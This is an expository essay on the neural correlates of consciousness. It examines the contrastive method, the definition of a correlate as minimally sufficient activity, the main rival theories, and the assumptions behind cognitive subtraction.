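# Neural correlates of consciousness: the contrastive method and its limits

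## Conscious and unconscious perception, and how they are measured

The neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a particular conscious experience, such as seeing a face or hearing a tone. Neuroscientists have searched for it mainly with the contrastive method, in which they compare brain activity when a person consciously perceives something with activity when the person's brain processes the same thing unconsciously. The modern search dates to 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for renewed work, partly because new brain imaging methods were becoming available. Researchers have since proposed many candidates but agree on little. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026), a review of recordings from inside the human brain, found no consensus even on whether the correlates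 include the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes.

The contrastive method depends on the brain responding to things that people do not notice. The best-known example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and insists that they guess its orientation, some of these patients answer "vertical" or "horizontal" correctly far more often than they would by chance.

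### Level and content

Researchers distinguish the level of consciousness, which is a person's overall state of wakefulness, from its contents, which are the specific things the person experiences. A patient under anaesthesia is not conscious, while a driver who is wide awake may still not be conscious of a particular road sign. Most work with the contrastive method concerns contents in people who are awake.

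Being conscious and perceiving particular things are connected, since someone in a coma sees nothing, and some researchers study them together. Stockart and colleagues describe recordings in which the primary auditory cortex of anaesthetised patients still responded strongly to trains of clicks, while the response of the surrounding cortex broke down. Even if the patients heard nothing, this does not by itself show that activity in the primary auditory cortex is insufficient for hearing, because a neural correlate of consciousness has to be sufficient only when the brain's background conditions are normal, and anaesthesia changes those conditions.

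### Experience and access

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, and much of the field has adopted the distinction. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to taste something or to be in pain. Block thought it could not be defined, and offered only rough synonyms and examples. He defined a state as access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He did not require speech, because chimpanzees might also have access-conscious states, but he called the ability to report a state the best practical guide to access.

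The blindsight patient's guess fails this test. The information affects the answer, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted.

Block thought it at least conceivable that experience and access could each occur without the other. His example of access without experience was an imagined "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind field simply comes to him, without any visual experience of it. His example of experience without access was someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

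Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, replied that such cases do not show any separation, and that on a plausible reading the two terms refer to one psychological phenomenon. The drill case does look vulnerable, because access consciousness, as Block defined it, requires only that information be available for use. The noise was arguably available before noon, even though nobody was using it. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, left room for the two to coincide in the brain, comparing them to the concepts of water and H2O, which are different concepts of the same thing.

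The distinction matters to experimenters because access is much easier to measure than experience. A person who says "I saw the word" has used information about the word to control speech, so the report is a case of access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) accordingly treats access as the source of much of the evidence for empirical theories. Experimenters have to infer experience from access. If a person briefly experienced a word but the information never became available for report, the person would say "nothing", and the experimenter would classify the trial as unconscious. Sorting trials by report therefore identifies correlates of access directly. Whether these are also correlates of experience depends on how closely access and experience go together, which Block and Kobes disagreed about.

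### Asking people and testing them

Experimenters have two main ways of deciding whether a stimulus was conscious. Subjective measures rely on what people say about their own experience. The simplest is a yes-or-no question: did you see it? A finer one is the perceptual awareness scale, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard built by letting volunteers devise their own categories for how clearly they had seen something. *Semantics for Subjective Measures of Perceptual Experience* gives its four points roughly as follows:

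1. No experience: any answer feels like a mere guess.
2. Brief glimpse: something was there, but the person cannot say what.
3. Almost clear experience: the person feels they saw the stimulus but is only somewhat sure.
4. Clear experience: there is no ambiguity.

Objective measures rely on performance. In a forced-choice task, for example, a person must say whether a picture showed a face or a house, guessing if necessary. Someone who does no better than chance over many trials counts as unaware of the difference.

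Conscious perception is hard to measure when people do better than chance at judging things they say they were not aware of. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found this in the nineteenth century, when they had people compare pressures on a finger and rate their awareness of the difference from 0 to 3. The participants chose correctly more often than chance even when they reported no awareness. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain in *New methods, old questions* that researchers still interpret such results in opposite ways. Those who trust subjective measures see perception without consciousness, and they worry that a forced choice may pick up the unconscious influence that the experimenter wanted to exclude. Those who trust objective measures think the person was conscious of something but too cautious to say so, since a report depends on how much evidence a person wants before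 saying "seen".

Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, used both measures in one experiment. In a brain scanner, 43 people were shown faces or houses for 16.7 milliseconds, with a patterned mask just before and after. On every trial they chose between "face" and "house" and pressed "visible" or "invisible". They were told to press "visible" even if they had only a vague idea of which it was.

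On half the trials the computer kept adjusting the mask, strengthening it after each "visible" answer and weakening it after each "invisible" one, so that the two answers came up about equally often. When people answered "invisible" on these trials, their sensitivity (d′, a measure of how well someone can tell two things apart, where zero means not at all) was still 1.20, or about 73 per cent correct for someone with no bias toward either answer. On other trials the mask was at full strength. People called 96 per cent of these invisible, but their sensitivity was 0.02, which is effectively chance. They therefore answered "invisible" both when they could still tell the stimuli apart and when they could not.

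The choice between the subjective and objective measures changed the brain results. On trials that people called invisible, activity in the visual areas most responsive to faces and places still clearly distinguished faces from houses. Under the full mask, the evidence for such a difference was weak. An experimenter who subtracts "unconscious" from "conscious" activity is therefore subtracting different activity depending on the measure. When Stein and colleagues compared visible with invisible trials by the objective measure, the differences were more widespread and included part of the frontal cortex. They found no frontal difference by the subjective measure. The frontal result does not show much on its own, because the objective comparison set a mask at 2 per cent contrast against one at 100 per cent, so the stimuli differed greatly as well as the experience. In the subjective comparison,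 the average mask contrasts were much closer, at about 8 and 12 per cent.

Two subjective measures can also disagree. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested SL, a woman who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex to a stroke. In two experiments, they showed her the same stimuli in her blind field. When she chose between "seen" and "guessed", she reported seeing on about 11 per cent of trials, and her guesses were often better than chance. When she used the awareness scale, she reported at least a glimpse on 65 per cent of trials, and her answers were no better than chance when she reported no experience. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that SL had poor conscious vision rather than blindsight.

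The case is convincing for telling light grey from dark grey. SL was 61 per cent correct when she said she had guessed, and with the scale she seems to have reported nearly all such "guesses" as glimpses, with 66 per cent correct. Colour fits less well. She "guessed" red or green with 60 per cent accuracy in the first experiment, but in the second she was at chance whether or not she reported a glimpse. A more generous way of reporting does not explain why she lost the ability. The questions also differed, since "did you see the colour or guess it?" is narrower than "how clear was your experience?"

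Subjective and objective measures sometimes agree. Kiefer, Frühauf and Kammer (2023), in *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, had people detect letters or tell upper from lower case, at high and low contrast, and calculated thresholds from both scale ratings and accuracy. The two sets of thresholds followed a comparable pattern. Jimenez and colleagues report evidence of subjective thresholds above, below and equal to objective ones. Some of the disagreement probably comes from asking people to report on one aspect of a stimulus and testing them on another.

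### What the recordings can resolve

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. It covers the whole brain and locates activity well, but it is slow. It can show that two regions respond more to seen words than to unseen ones, but usually not which region responded first. This makes it hard to tell whether the activity underlies the experience or merely follows it.

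Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Both track brain activity far more closely in time than fMRI does, but they don't locate it precisely. Different arrangements of active cortex can produce the same pattern at the scalp, so researchers have to estimate where a signal came from. Both methods are poor at detecting activity deep in the brain, and EEG signals also scatter before they reach the scalp.

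Electrodes inside the brain avoid much of this compromise. Surgeons implant them in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and researchers can run perception experiments while the electrodes are in place. According to Stockart and colleagues, a standard contact picks up the combined activity of neurons within about 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex, with a signal-to-noise ratio ten to a hundred times higher than at the scalp. But surgeons place the electrodes according to medical need, so coverage is patchy and differs from patient to patient. It is often thin in the occipital and parietal lobes, which limits the study of vision. Because the patients have epilepsy, researchers also have to remove abnormal activity and check that an effect appears in patients whose seizures start in different places.

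Finer wires can record single neurons. Researchers need this resolution to distinguish a cell that responds to what the person sees from a neighbouring cell that helps prepare the button press. The samples are very small, typically a few neurons per patient, and most of the human data come from the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus. In monkeys, researchers can place dense arrays of electrodes wherever they choose, but these studies usually involve two heavily trained animals, which cannot describe their experience.

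These limits matter most when an experiment finds no difference. If seen and unseen stimuli produce the same scalp EEG over the frontal lobes, frontal activity may be the same for both, or it may differ only in a few thousand neurons, which scalp EEG cannot detect.

### The theories and the prefrontal question

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite one review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and another that found that only 7 per cent of experiments in the field tested more than one theory at once. Four theories come up constantly in arguments over the NCC.

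- According to **global neuronal workspace theory**, a content becomes conscious when activity suddenly "ignites" and broadcasts it across the brain, through a network that includes neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.
- According to **higher-order theories**, a representation in the sensory cortex is not enough for consciousness. The brain must also represent or index that representation, and most versions place this further step in the prefrontal cortex.
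- According to **recurrent processing theory**, perceptual consciousness is feedback activity among sensory areas.
- According to **integrated information theory**, consciousness goes with the part of the brain where integrated information is at its maximum, which its proponents expect to be a "hot zone" toward the back, across the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes.

The sharpest anatomical disagreement is about the prefrontal cortex. Researchers agree that it is often more active when people report seeing something, but they disagree about what this activity does. It could be part of the basis of the experience, as workspace theorists and most higher-order theorists expect. It could also come before the experience, for instance by helping to select which stimulus becomes conscious, or after it, as the person judges what they saw and prepares to report it.

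The evidence so far is mixed. Electrodes in the human prefrontal cortex have recorded stronger responses to faint patterns that participants saw than to equally faint ones they missed, even when participants could not yet prepare their answer. Participants still had to report eventually, so some of the activity may reflect a decision. When people watched faces without reporting them, Stockart and colleagues found a signal related to seeing in the visual cortex but not in the frontal or parietal cortex. They caution that this does not prove the signal is absent there, since their electrodes may have been too coarse to detect it.

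Positive findings are also hard to use as evidence. Workspace theorists already expect activity at the back of the brain to accompany seeing, because they think sensory areas carry the content that the workspace broadcasts. Refuting their view requires showing that this posterior activity is enough for seeing without any prefrontal contribution. If researchers cannot decode what a person sees from prefrontal activity, that does not settle the question either, because on some versions of the cognitive theories prefrontal neurons only point to the sensory areas that represent the content. Patients who have lost prefrontal tissue and still see normally would be more direct evidence, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the known cases.

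## What counts as a neural correlate: minimally sufficient activity

The term "neural correlate of consciousness" came into wide use before anyone had defined it precisely. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, asked how the neural activity that correlates with consciousness differs from the activity that does not. They did not define a correlate, and they thought it was too early to define consciousness. But they did distinguish what consciousness requires from where it is located, and later definitions kept that distinction. The reticular activating system, deep in the brainstem, has to keep the cortex active, but they thought it misleading to locate consciousness there, like treating the power supply as the characteristic part of a television set.

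Crick was more specific in his 1994 book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, where he hoped that scientists might one day say that you perceive red "if and only if" certain neurons behave in a certain way. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, points out that this phrase makes the activity both sufficient, so that you see red whenever it occurs, and necessary, so that you never see red without it.

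The philosopher David Chalmers dropped the requirement of necessity. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000), he defined a correlate as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, where each state of the system "is sufficient, under conditions C, for the corresponding state of consciousness". Koch gave a shorter version in 2004 and again, with colleagues, in 2016: "the minimum neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any one specific conscious percept". Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, treats the 2016 wording as a special case of Chalmers's definition. But the shorter version leaves out the conditions, which are important. Lepauvre and Melloni (2021), in *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*, restored them with the phrase "given the appropriate enabling conditions".

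### The formal statement

Let N be some neural activity, E an experience, and C a range of cases, such as all those in which an awake person with an undamaged brain is looking at something. N is a neural correlate of E under C if it meets two requirements:

1. Sufficiency: in every case within C in which N occurs, the person has E.
2. Minimality: no proper part of N is sufficient in this sense. For any smaller part, there is some case within C in which that part occurs and the person does not have E.

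Sufficiency always concerns a range of cases. As Chalmers put it, there is no such thing as a single-case correlation. If some activity accompanies an experience once, so does everything else happening in the brain at that moment.

Without minimality, the activity of the whole brain would count as a correlate of every experience. Fink imagines hearing a chord at the opera. The total state of the listener's brain is sufficient for hearing one note in the chord, but also for seeing the soprano's red dress and feeling the discomfort of the chair. That total state may also never occur again, so we would learn almost nothing about hearing that note by identifying it.

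Chalmers left out necessity because the brain might have more than one way of producing the same experience. For example, two systems might each be able to produce pain without always being active together. Both would seem to be correlates of pain, yet neither would be necessary. Fink adds that neurons die all the time without any noticeable change in experience, and that patients sometimes regain abilities after brain damage. A necessity requirement would also rule out that a silicon implant could replace damaged tissue and preserve the experience. A definition shouldn't settle these questions about how brains work in advance.

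### A toy case

Suppose a person sees red whenever regions A and B are both active or region D is active, and at no other time. Any combination that includes D, or both A and B, is sufficient for the experience. Only two are minimal: A with B, and D alone. A with D is not minimal because D is sufficient by itself. The experience therefore has two correlates, and none of the three regions is necessary for it.

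Now suppose that each region is active on a random half of trials, independently of the others. The person sees red on five trials in eight. D is active on 80 per cent of the red trials and none of the others, while A and B are each active on 60 per cent of the red trials and 33 per cent of the others. An experimenter who compared only these averages would probably conclude that D is the correlate and that A and B merely contribute. To discover that A and B together form a second correlate, the experimenter would have to look at the trials on which D was inactive, because on those trials the person sees red exactly when A and B are both active.

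A different problem arises if two regions, A and B, are always active together. If A's activity guarantees the experience, so does B's, and each counts as a correlate by itself. Chalmers noticed a similar difficulty with areas in which many cells redundantly carry the same content, and he proposed treating perfectly correlated systems as a single correlate. But if the brain stored an experience in memory exactly when the activity underlying that experience occurred, his rule would merge the memory process with that activity. The only way to keep a consequence out of the correlate is to include cases in C where the consequence occurs without the experience, or the experience without the consequence.

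### Which experience

E can be anything from being conscious at all to seeing a horizontal line in one spot. For specific contents, Chalmers also required that the neural system itself represent what the person experiences. Researchers can judge this roughly from what a neuron normally responds to. A neural state that accompanied the experience of horizontal lines for no discernible reason would be a much weaker finding, because researchers couldn't use it to predict what happens with lines at other angles.

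The extra requirement also makes it less certain that a correlate exists. If consciousness depends systematically on the brain, the state of the whole brain is sufficient for any given experience, and some part of it must be minimally sufficient. But the content of an experience might emerge from several systems, none of which has matching content.

Koch and his colleagues distinguished these content-specific correlates from the "full NCC", the neural basis of being conscious regardless of content. They identified the full NCC with the union of all the content-specific ones. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, call this a mistake. They think any link between the two is more likely to involve the intersection of the content-specific correlates, meaning what they all have in common.

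The union seems too large to be minimally sufficient. Anyone who sees a face is conscious, so activity that suffices for seeing a face also suffices for being conscious, and the neurons for every other possible content are superfluous. The union is still useful as a map of all the tissue that contributes to any content. But the intersection could easily be too small. If seeing faces and hearing tones depend on separate neurons, their correlates might share nothing, or share something that produces no experience by itself.

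### Which conditions

Chalmers considered several ranges of cases for C, and they give very different results.

| Cases included in C | Result |
|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | The correlate has to include a large part of the brain, since no small region could produce the experience alone |
| Normal brains in everyday surroundings | Far too much qualifies, perhaps even activity in the retina, because every stage of vision normally matches what the person sees |
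| Normal brains, with unusual inputs as well | Experimenters can separate the stimulus from the experience, for instance by showing each eye a different image |
| Normal brains, with unusual inputs and limited brain stimulation | Experimenters can also separate a region from the regions that normally drive it |
| Damaged brains as well | Almost any candidate fails, because damage elsewhere can stop it from supporting the experience |

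As a first pass, Chalmers proposed that C, the range of conditions in which the activity must be sufficient for the experience, should cover normal brains, including those given unusual inputs and limited stimulation. Kleiner thinks the choice of C probably makes a huge difference to what an experiment finds. As C widens, any given activity is less likely to guarantee the experience in every condition, so correlates tend to grow.

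Chalmers distinguished the total NCC from the core NCC. The total NCC contains everything physically required for the experience, so it guarantees the experience in any circumstances. The core NCC is the part that guarantees it when the rest of the brain is working normally. He adapted the terms from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who had distinguished the core and total realisers of a mental state. *Two neural correlates of consciousness* (Block, 2005) illustrates the distinction with the experience of seeing motion. The core NCC of this experience is probably activity in MT/V5, a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex, together with feedback loops between it and earlier visual areas. The rest of the total NCC consists of the conditions that make this activity sufficient for the experience.

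The fusiform face area is a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces. Klein and colleagues remark that nobody expects to produce the experience of a face by running a current through a piece of this area in a petri dish. Activity there is therefore not sufficient on its own for seeing a face. It might still be sufficient under C, since the tissue in the dish is not part of a normally functioning brain.

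Klein and colleagues also ask what the enabling conditions do. If they merely switched the core on, an electric current could replace them and the tissue in the dish would have an experience. They must instead contribute as oxygen contributes to the flame when someone strikes a match. The experience then depends on them as much as on the core, and researchers call one part the core only because it differs between experiences. Klein and colleagues conclude that the field is looking for something that is not minimally sufficient. This is a fair objection to the short definition, but it has less force against Chalmers, who claimed only sufficiency under C, although his core is then relative to a choice that researchers have made.

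Block asked how much of the brain could be removed without eliminating the experience of motion. He suggested that the areas responsible for access might be dispensable, and cited monkeys that had lost the frontal, parietal and upper temporal areas of one hemisphere. The surgeons left the visual system on that side intact and cut off visual input to the other side. The monkeys stopped responding to visual stimuli, at least for a time. But if the emotional system in the damaged hemisphere was intact, they moved their eyes and heads as if exploring the scene, whereas monkeys without a primary visual cortex stare fixedly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because eye movements can follow a stimulus the animal does not experience.

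Researchers usually count arousal among the background conditions, but Bachmann and Hudetz (2014), in *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research*, include it in the correlate. They describe consciousness as the product of two factors, the level of activity set by the brain's arousal systems and the content carried by its sensory systems. On their account, consciousness is absent if either factor is zero, and only the two together are sufficient for it.

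Much of this disagreement is about C. Among people who are wide awake, arousal hardly varies, so the content-carrying activity may be sufficient. If C also includes people under anaesthesia, the same activity can occur without any experience, and arousal must be part of N. Bachmann and Hudetz also suggest that the two factors combine inside single cells. Some large cortical neurons receive sensory signals near the cell body and modulating signals on distant branches, and they fire in bursts when both arrive together. If consciousness depends on these bursts, researchers cannot separate the correlate from its background by location alone.

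Chalmers excluded brain damage from C because a lesion can change which activity supports an experience. If a surgeon cuts the connections leading out of a region, the region may stay active while the experience disappears. Its activity could still have been the correlate in the intact brain, where its signals reached the rest of the cortex. Almost any candidate would fail if such cases counted against it. Chalmers looked for a principled way to separate informative lesions from misleading ones but did not find one.

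The opposite result, in which a region is destroyed and the experience survives, is just as hard to interpret. In the toy case, a person who loses D can still see red using A and B. Patients who see normally after losing prefrontal tissue would therefore show that this tissue is not necessary for seeing, but not that its activity had never been part of a sufficient set. They would be much stronger evidence against a theory on which nobody can see without that tissue.

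Chalmers had reservations about lesion studies, but he accepted some cases as indirect evidence about which visual pathway correlates with experience in normal brains. In one such case, a patient known as D.F. could not consciously identify a slot but could easily post an envelope through it.

### Fink's objections

Fink argues that correlates defined in Chalmers's way would be disappointing even if researchers found them. One complaint is that Chalmers defined a correlate as a system, which exists whether or not it is in the relevant state. Someone who never tastes jackfruit could still have the neural system for tasting it, so the system correlates only with the capacity for the experience. Fink concedes that making the state or event the correlate, as the formal statement above does, easily fixes this. Chalmers himself spoke of particular neural states when discussing particular experiences.

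A more serious complaint is that the absence of sufficient activity does not rule out an experience. An anaesthetist wants to know that a patient is not in pain. If the monitor detects no known correlate of pain, the patient might still be in pain through a different one, just as the person in the toy case can see red while D is inactive. Fink thinks we could never be sure that we had found every correlate.

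He is right about the logic, but adding necessity to the definition would not help the anaesthetist, who would still have to find out whether any activity was necessary. The absence of every known correlate is also evidence against pain, and that evidence gets stronger the longer researchers search without finding other correlates.

Fink also objects that scientists talk about "the" NCC, while Chalmers's definition allows several. Chalmers answers that the number is an empirical question, so researchers can propose that an experience has a single correlate without building this into the definition.

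The last objection is about testing theories. According to integrated information theory, a brain whose neurons are all silent but able to fire may be conscious. According to recurrent processing theory, it is not, because there is no feedback. But if each theory identifies only something sufficient for consciousness, both can be right despite this apparent disagreement, and no experiment could decide between them.

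I think the objection is mistaken about where the theories conflict. As Fink describes recurrent processing theory, its proponents already hold that feedback is necessary for consciousness, which contradicts the rival theory however "neural correlate" is defined. A decisive experiment would also need a way to tell whether a silent brain is conscious, and Fink acknowledges that no definition provides one.

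His alternative, "NCC2.0", still requires each individual neural event to be minimally sufficient. It adds that all the neural events that suffice for a given type of experience, and no others, must share some feature, such as feedback. Joint activity in A and B would need to have something in common with activity in D that other brain activity lacks. If researchers knew this feature and could not find it in a patient, they would have grounds for concluding that the patient was not having the experience.

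This is a good hypothesis to investigate but risky as a definition. Fink accepts that there may be no such feature, or that it may be too complicated to find. If A and B shared nothing relevant with D, seeing red would have no correlate by his definition, even though researchers had found two sets of activity that each guaranteed the experience.

### What kind of guarantee

Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, largely accept Chalmers's definition but ask what "sufficient" means in it. They compare three possibilities:

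- Logical sufficiency: it would be a contradiction for N to occur without E, as it would be for a bachelor to be married.
- Metaphysical sufficiency: the natures of N and E make it impossible for N to occur without E.
- Physical sufficiency: given the laws of nature that actually hold, N brings E with it.

They judge each by whether it fits how researchers use the term, is coherent, and stays neutral between theories. Logical sufficiency does badly on these criteria. If it held, researchers could in principle work out what a person was experiencing from the brain state by reasoning alone, whereas in practice they have to ask. It also conflicts with our apparent ability to conceive of "zombies", beings physically identical to us but without experience. Similarly, we can know a lot about the activity of a brain organoid, a cluster of several million neurons that scientists grow from stem cells,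 and still sensibly ask whether it is conscious.

Owen and Guta choose physical sufficiency, which is compatible with both materialism and dualism. They warn against confusing it with causation. The definition leaves open whether N causes E, constitutes it, or is related to it in some other way.

The conclusion is sound, although Chalmers had already said that he meant possibility under the laws of nature. One of their arguments is weaker. They object that the stronger kinds of sufficiency would by definition prevent N from accompanying a different experience instead of E. Physical sufficiency also prevents this, for any N that is sufficient for E under C. In either case, researchers have to discover which activity is sufficient.

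Owen and Guta also accept a limit similar to the one that troubled Fink. Suppose an unresponsive patient has activity confined to the back of the cortex, with signals passing back and forth only within that region. A global workspace theorist would judge the patient unconscious, while a proponent of integrated information theory might not. The correlates found in healthy people don't settle the question, because the patient's brain lies outside C. Owen and Guta conclude that doctors would also need a well-supported theory.

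### What evidence the definition requires

To show that N is sufficient for E, researchers would have to find E in every case within C where N occurs, including cases with unusual stimuli or limited brain stimulation. They would also have to vary what else the person is experiencing. Klein and colleagues complain that researchers rarely consider whether the same activity might suffice for an experience in one context but not in another.

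To show that N is minimal, researchers need a case, for each part of N, in which that part is active and the experience is absent. A recording of a whole network becoming active at once does not provide this, however reliably the network accompanies the experience.

Ordinary contrasts fall well short of both requirements. If an experimenter compares seeing a face with seeing a house, any activity that both experiences need cancels out. Klein and colleagues would still let the experimenter conclude that the remaining activity suffices for seeing a face in an awake person with an intact brain. Even that conclusion seems too strong, because two averages can differ even if the activity occurred without the experience on many trials.

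Kleiner proposes using data on "co-activation", a record of which neural states occurred with which experiences. Researchers could then check directly whether a given state ever occurred without the experience, and whether a smaller system would also have been sufficient. The proposal is mathematical, and Kleiner has not yet applied it to recordings.

It is easier to show that a neural system is not a correlate of consciousness than to show that it is one. Chalmers thought that existing methods could give good evidence against a candidate, but that positive proposals remained highly speculative. One well-established case in which the neural activity occurs without the experience, under the relevant conditions, is enough to show that the activity is not sufficient. But the experience must clearly be absent. Stein and colleagues found activity that distinguished faces from houses on trials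 that participants called invisible. This is evidence that the activity is not sufficient only if participants saw nothing of the faces or houses on those trials, which is in doubt because their answers were above chance.

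## How the contrastive method works and what it assumes

The psychologist Bernard Baars gave the contrastive method its name and much of its rationale. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Baars (1988) proposed collecting pairs of mental events that are as alike as possible, except that one is conscious and the other is not, and asking what else distinguishes them. For example, the feeling of a chair is conscious just after you sit down but usually not a few minutes later, though Baars thought the nervous system still represents it. He also compared a 30-decibel sound before and after a listener gets used to it, and the memory of breakfast before and after it comes to mind.

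Baars reasoned that scientists can study something only if they can compare its presence with its absence. Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, remark that the concept of gravity would have been useless if Newton could not have imagined zero gravity. But people cannot watch their own consciousness come and go, because they lose the ability to observe as they fall asleep. Baars therefore treated both conscious and unconscious events as inferred from behaviour. He counted an event as conscious if the person could report it immediately and someone could check the report. He counted an event as unconscious if there was strong evidence that it had occurred but the person could not report it even under the best conditions.

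Baars used an experiment published by Pani in 1982 as a prototype for the contrastive method. Pani had people memorise a shape and then judge which of two new figures resembled it more. With practice, they became less conscious of picturing the shape, but their accuracy did not fall. When Pani made the two figures harder to tell apart, the mental image tended to come back. The participants evidently used some representation of the shape throughout, so Baars could ask how the conscious version differed from the unconscious one.

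Baars compared psychological events, and he wanted to start with the clear cases. He thought that researchers had spent too much effort on disputed ones, such as subliminal perception and blindsight, and that the methods of the time might not be able to locate the exact boundary of consciousness. Brain researchers ended up working close to that boundary because they needed people to be conscious of a stimulus on some trials and unconscious of nearly the same stimulus on others, which is easiest to arrange when the stimulus is faint or very brief.

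### The subtraction

Brain researchers turned the contrast into a subtraction, taking average activity on conscious trials minus average activity on unconscious trials. In *Donders is dead*, Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) trace this kind of reasoning to Franciscus Donders, a nineteenth-century scientist who timed people's reactions. Donders measured how long people took simply to respond and how long they took when they first had to choose a response. He treated the extra time as the time needed for choosing.

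Suppose an experimenter flashes faces at people, who see about half of them, and measures the average activity in three brain regions. The numbers here are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Region | Seen | Unseen | Seen minus unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Face area | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Prefrontal region | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Kleiner writes the same comparison as a regression. For each voxel, the small unit of volume a brain scanner measures, the model is Y = b₀ + b₁X, plus terms for factors such as the person's age. Y is the voxel's activity, and X is 1 on seen trials and 0 on unseen trials. A voxel with the face area's values would have b₀ = 5, its average on unseen trials, and b₁ = 3, the difference between seen and unseen trials. The experimenter then tests whether a difference of this size would be surprising if the true difference were zero.

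Even if the experiment was perfect, the table doesn't show that the neural correlate consists of only the face area and the prefrontal region. Early visual activity isn't sufficient for seeing the face, because it was just as strong when people missed the face, but it could still be an essential part of a larger set that is sufficient. Perhaps people see the face only when all three regions are as active as they were on the seen trials. The correlate would then include all three, but the subtraction would have removed the early visual activity because it removes everything the two conditions share.

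### What the inference assumes

To conclude even that the remaining differences belong to consciousness, and that nothing else distinguishes the conditions, the experimenter has to assume four things:

1. The conditions differ only in whether the person is conscious of the face.
2. Every trial is in the right group.
3. The measure would detect any relevant difference in activity.
4. Activity adds up, so that activity on seen trials equals the unconscious activity plus whatever consciousness contributes.

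According to Lepauvre and Melloni, the method's core assumption is that if the external input is controlled and only perception varies, the difference in brain activity directly reflects consciousness. They consider this too simple, because other processes regularly come before or after a conscious experience and vary along with it. If people were more alert on the trials on which they saw the face, and alertness alone raised prefrontal activity from 1 to 4, the table would look the same, but the prefrontal difference would have nothing to do with the experience of seeing a face.

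Baars was aware of the problem. He asked whether practised skills might be unconscious because the brain stores them in a different format, and whether a weak stimulus might go unnoticed because the neural activity it causes is too brief, rather than because the stimulus has too little energy. Pani's experiment has a similar weakness. People also got faster and more accurate as the mental image faded, so any difference in their brains could reflect practice.

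In *Problems in the "functional" investigations of Consciousness*, Overgaard points out that nobody would look for the neural basis of consciousness by subtracting a brain image of someone attending to something visual from one of the same person moving a foot up and down. The result would reflect all the differences between the two activities. Subtracting unconscious from conscious perception avoids this problem only if the two involve the same information processing, which Overgaard thinks unlikely.

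Baars's own theory suggests that experimenters cannot match the conscious and unconscious conditions completely. Baars and McGovern argue that conscious events give access to memory, decision-making and many other systems, while unconscious events stay relatively isolated. If so, conscious perception will normally set off processing that unconscious perception does not. Someone who thinks that the experience of a face depends only on the visual cortex would expect the same result from the subtraction, but would call the additional processing an effect of the experience, while Baars considers it a discovery about what consciousness does.

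Baars's remedy was to use many different contrasts and require a theory to explain them all. His examples included masked stimuli, unattended speech and the unnoticed meanings of ambiguous words, among others. Using many contrasts helps if each has a different flaw, because a difference found in all of them is then less likely to come from any one flaw. It does not help with a flaw they share. For example, if people report the stimulus in every conscious condition and in none of the unconscious ones, activity related to reporting will appear in every contrast.

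Random mistakes in sorting trials can have milder effects, mostly making real differences harder to find. Suppose that people in the invented experiment saw the face on 20 per cent of the trials labelled "unseen". If those trials resembled the other seen trials, the face area's "unseen" average would be 5.6 instead of 5, and the difference would shrink from 3 to 2.4. The prefrontal difference would shrink by the same proportion. Systematic mistakes are worse because, if cautious people say "unseen" whenever they are unsure, the experimenter is partly comparing confident trials with unconfident ones and may find a difference that reflects confidence.

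A subtraction can also give zero because the measure has missed a real difference. If seeing the face raises the activity of half the neurons in the early visual cortex from 9 to 12 and lowers the other half from 9 to 6, the average stays at 9 and the scanner shows no difference. Kleiner adds that a non-significant difference in a voxel does not show that there is no difference, so ruling that region out of the correlate is, strictly speaking, a mistake. Researchers often read the blank areas on a map of significant voxels as uninvolved.

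Psychologists call the assumption that activity adds up "pure insertion". *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the idea that separable mental processes exist and, at least roughly, do not influence one another. An experimenter could then insert one process into a task without changing the rest. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) argues that the assumption does not hold for how neurons carry out mental processes.

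Activity in the face area rose from 5 to 8. The increase could be an extra 3 units from a separate process, as pure insertion implies, but seeing the face could also coincide with a 60 per cent amplification of the existing response. If another face produced an unconscious response of 10, the same amplification would bring the total to 16, and the subtraction would give 6. An experimenter who assumed addition would think that the conscious component had doubled, although the amplification was the same. There would also be no separate component to find, only a stronger version of the original response. Amplification is a real possibility because recurrent processing theory and workspace theory both involve interactions between regions that could produce it.

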